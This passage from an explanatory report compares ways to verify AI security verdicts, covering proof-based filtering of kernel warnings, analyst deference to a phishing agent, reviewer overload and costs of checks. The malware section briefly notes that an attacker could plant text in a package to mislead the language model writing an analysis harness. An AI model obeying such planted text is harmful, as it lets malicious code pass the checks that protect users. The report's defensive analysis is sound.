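The other systems were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate but missed 27.5 to 45.0% of the bugs. At the previous section's prices of $10 per review and $990 per miss, BugLens would save $250 in reviews compared with EVIDENT but cause $13,860 of damage from missed bugs.

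With GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker language model, EVIDENT removed only 78 false alarms in this test and left 47 warnings unresolved, but it still kept every bug because unresolved warnings stay in the queue. This protection was lost when GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing Eva's results. It missed four bugs and removed four fewer false alarms. Three of the four misses came from errors about how the C language handles whole numbers.

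EVIDENT costs about 50 cents and takes 10 minutes per warning. Its proofs apply to the harness, and the checks in step 3 can't guarantee that the harness preserves everything that matters in the kernel. EVIDENT missed none of 40 bugs, but its true miss rate could still be about 7%, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from the same detector. EVIDENT also leaves many false alarms in place, often because Eva is not precise enough or because the harness uses simplified versions of other kernel functions.

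### What a proof could settle about malware

An analyser could rule out a specific claim about a package, such as that it sends a saved password over the network or that a suspicious function ever runs. A flag based only on that claim could then be removed. No analyser can prove that a package is "not malicious" without a formal definition of "malicious".

Li and colleagues did not test EVIDENT on malware, which would be harder to analyse than kernel drivers. Many packages are written in Python or JavaScript, which can build new code while running. EVIDENT's checks also assume that the language model is trying to write a fair harness, but a malware author could plant text to mislead it. However, code that the analyser can't follow stays flagged, so attackers wouldn't gain by making their code hard to analyse.

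Having an ordinary program make the final decision is not enough by itself. *MARS* describes a system in which a language model makes claims about a file and fixed rules turn those claims into a verdict. For all six models tested on 1,195 program files, this was less accurate than asking the model directly for a verdict. The rules made the verdicts easier to inspect and recalculate, but they used only the model's claims, whereas Eva analyses the code. Project Ire's validator is between the two because it compares the model's claims with logged results from other tools.

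### A person as the last check

People can find out things that no file contains, such as whether a colleague scheduled a backup job, but they may defer to the model. Bono (2025) tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using Microsoft's phishing agent and 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some of its verdicts and substituting plausible reasons.

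| | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed phishing that the agent had called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged harmless email that the agent had called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged harmless email that the agent had called harmless | 14% | 35% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. The analysts deferred to the agent mainly when it labeled an email safe.

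Analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the phishing it had passed. Bono nevertheless concludes that having analysts review passed emails brings little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically, which catches none of the phishing. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 reported emails are phishing and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, as in the experiment. The agent would pass 24 phishing emails. Analysts who reviewed everything it passed and saw its verdicts would catch about 13 of them, but would also flag about 120 harmless emails. Without the verdicts, they would catch about 20 and flag about 300 harmless emails. Neither option is attractive, so a trained classifier should check the passed emails first.

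Other studies suggest that people defer to AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions on which the AI had low confidence adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied on AI less blindly if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations helped when they were easy to verify, but could otherwise increase over-reliance. An interface could therefore ask for the analyst's verdict first, then show the model's verdict with the lines of code it is based on.

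*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security team whose analysts overruled their AI assistant outright on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample linked in an alert's documentation as if it were on the computer. Five of the other six disagreements were about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a detection rule matched, which a written policy could settle. The analysts overturned no benign drafts, perhaps because those drafts were right, or perhaps because of the deference that Bono measured.

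The other limit is how many reports people can review. LWN reports an estimate by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, that the share of real flaws among its security reports fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30 as people began submitting AI-written ones. Volume can strain reviewers even when most reports are correct. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, as saying that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them now correct, and that the team has had to bring in more maintainers. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that people from more than 25 open-source projects saw the same trend as curl. Many reports are also duplicates, which led Linus Torvalds to call the kernel list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security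 reports*. Grouping duplicates saves reading time, as long as the reviewer can still give each finding its own verdict.

Letting a model answer "suspicious" sends hard cases to people, but the queue can be long. The system in *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) flags or escalates 77% of malware and clears 94% of benign files. At those rates, the registry in the running example would spend 86 hours reviewing 515 packages at 10 minutes each, and 23 malicious packages would still go unreviewed.

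### Matching the check to the verdict

The table applies the costs above to the 825 flagged packages in the running example. These costs come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | Cost for 825 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Labelled past verdicts | How likely a verdict is to be right | Very little after training |
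| Second language model | The evidence, without the first model's reasoning | Whether the evidence seems to support the verdict | $90 |
| Program analysis | Readable code and an exact claim | That the claimed behaviour can't happen | $410 |
| Reproduction | A safe place to run the item, and the right trigger | That the behaviour does happen | $1,480 |
| Human review | Time, and access to outside records | Whether somebody authorised the behaviour | $8,250 |

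Only the trained classifier is cheap enough to check all 6,575 packages that the model passed, since reproduction alone would cost about $11,800. It is also the best choice when the operator has plenty of labels and the verdict depends on patterns across many items, such as the age of publishers' accounts. A second language model suits alerts, where the check is whether a set of written records supports the verdict. For phishing, a disposable browser can show where a link leads and what the page collects, but a payment request with no link gives the browser nothing to open, so somebody has to call the supposed sender.

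Checks can also run in sequence, but by the product rule, every check that can remove a flag may lower recall. Reproduction avoids this if a failed attempt passes the package to the next check. In the charting example, the classifier deferred the attacker's version to an analyst. Before the analyst reviewed it, the system could run the new installation code in isolation for about $2. If the code sent out the user's passwords, the registry could block the package at once. If nothing happened, the package would stay in the analyst's queue.
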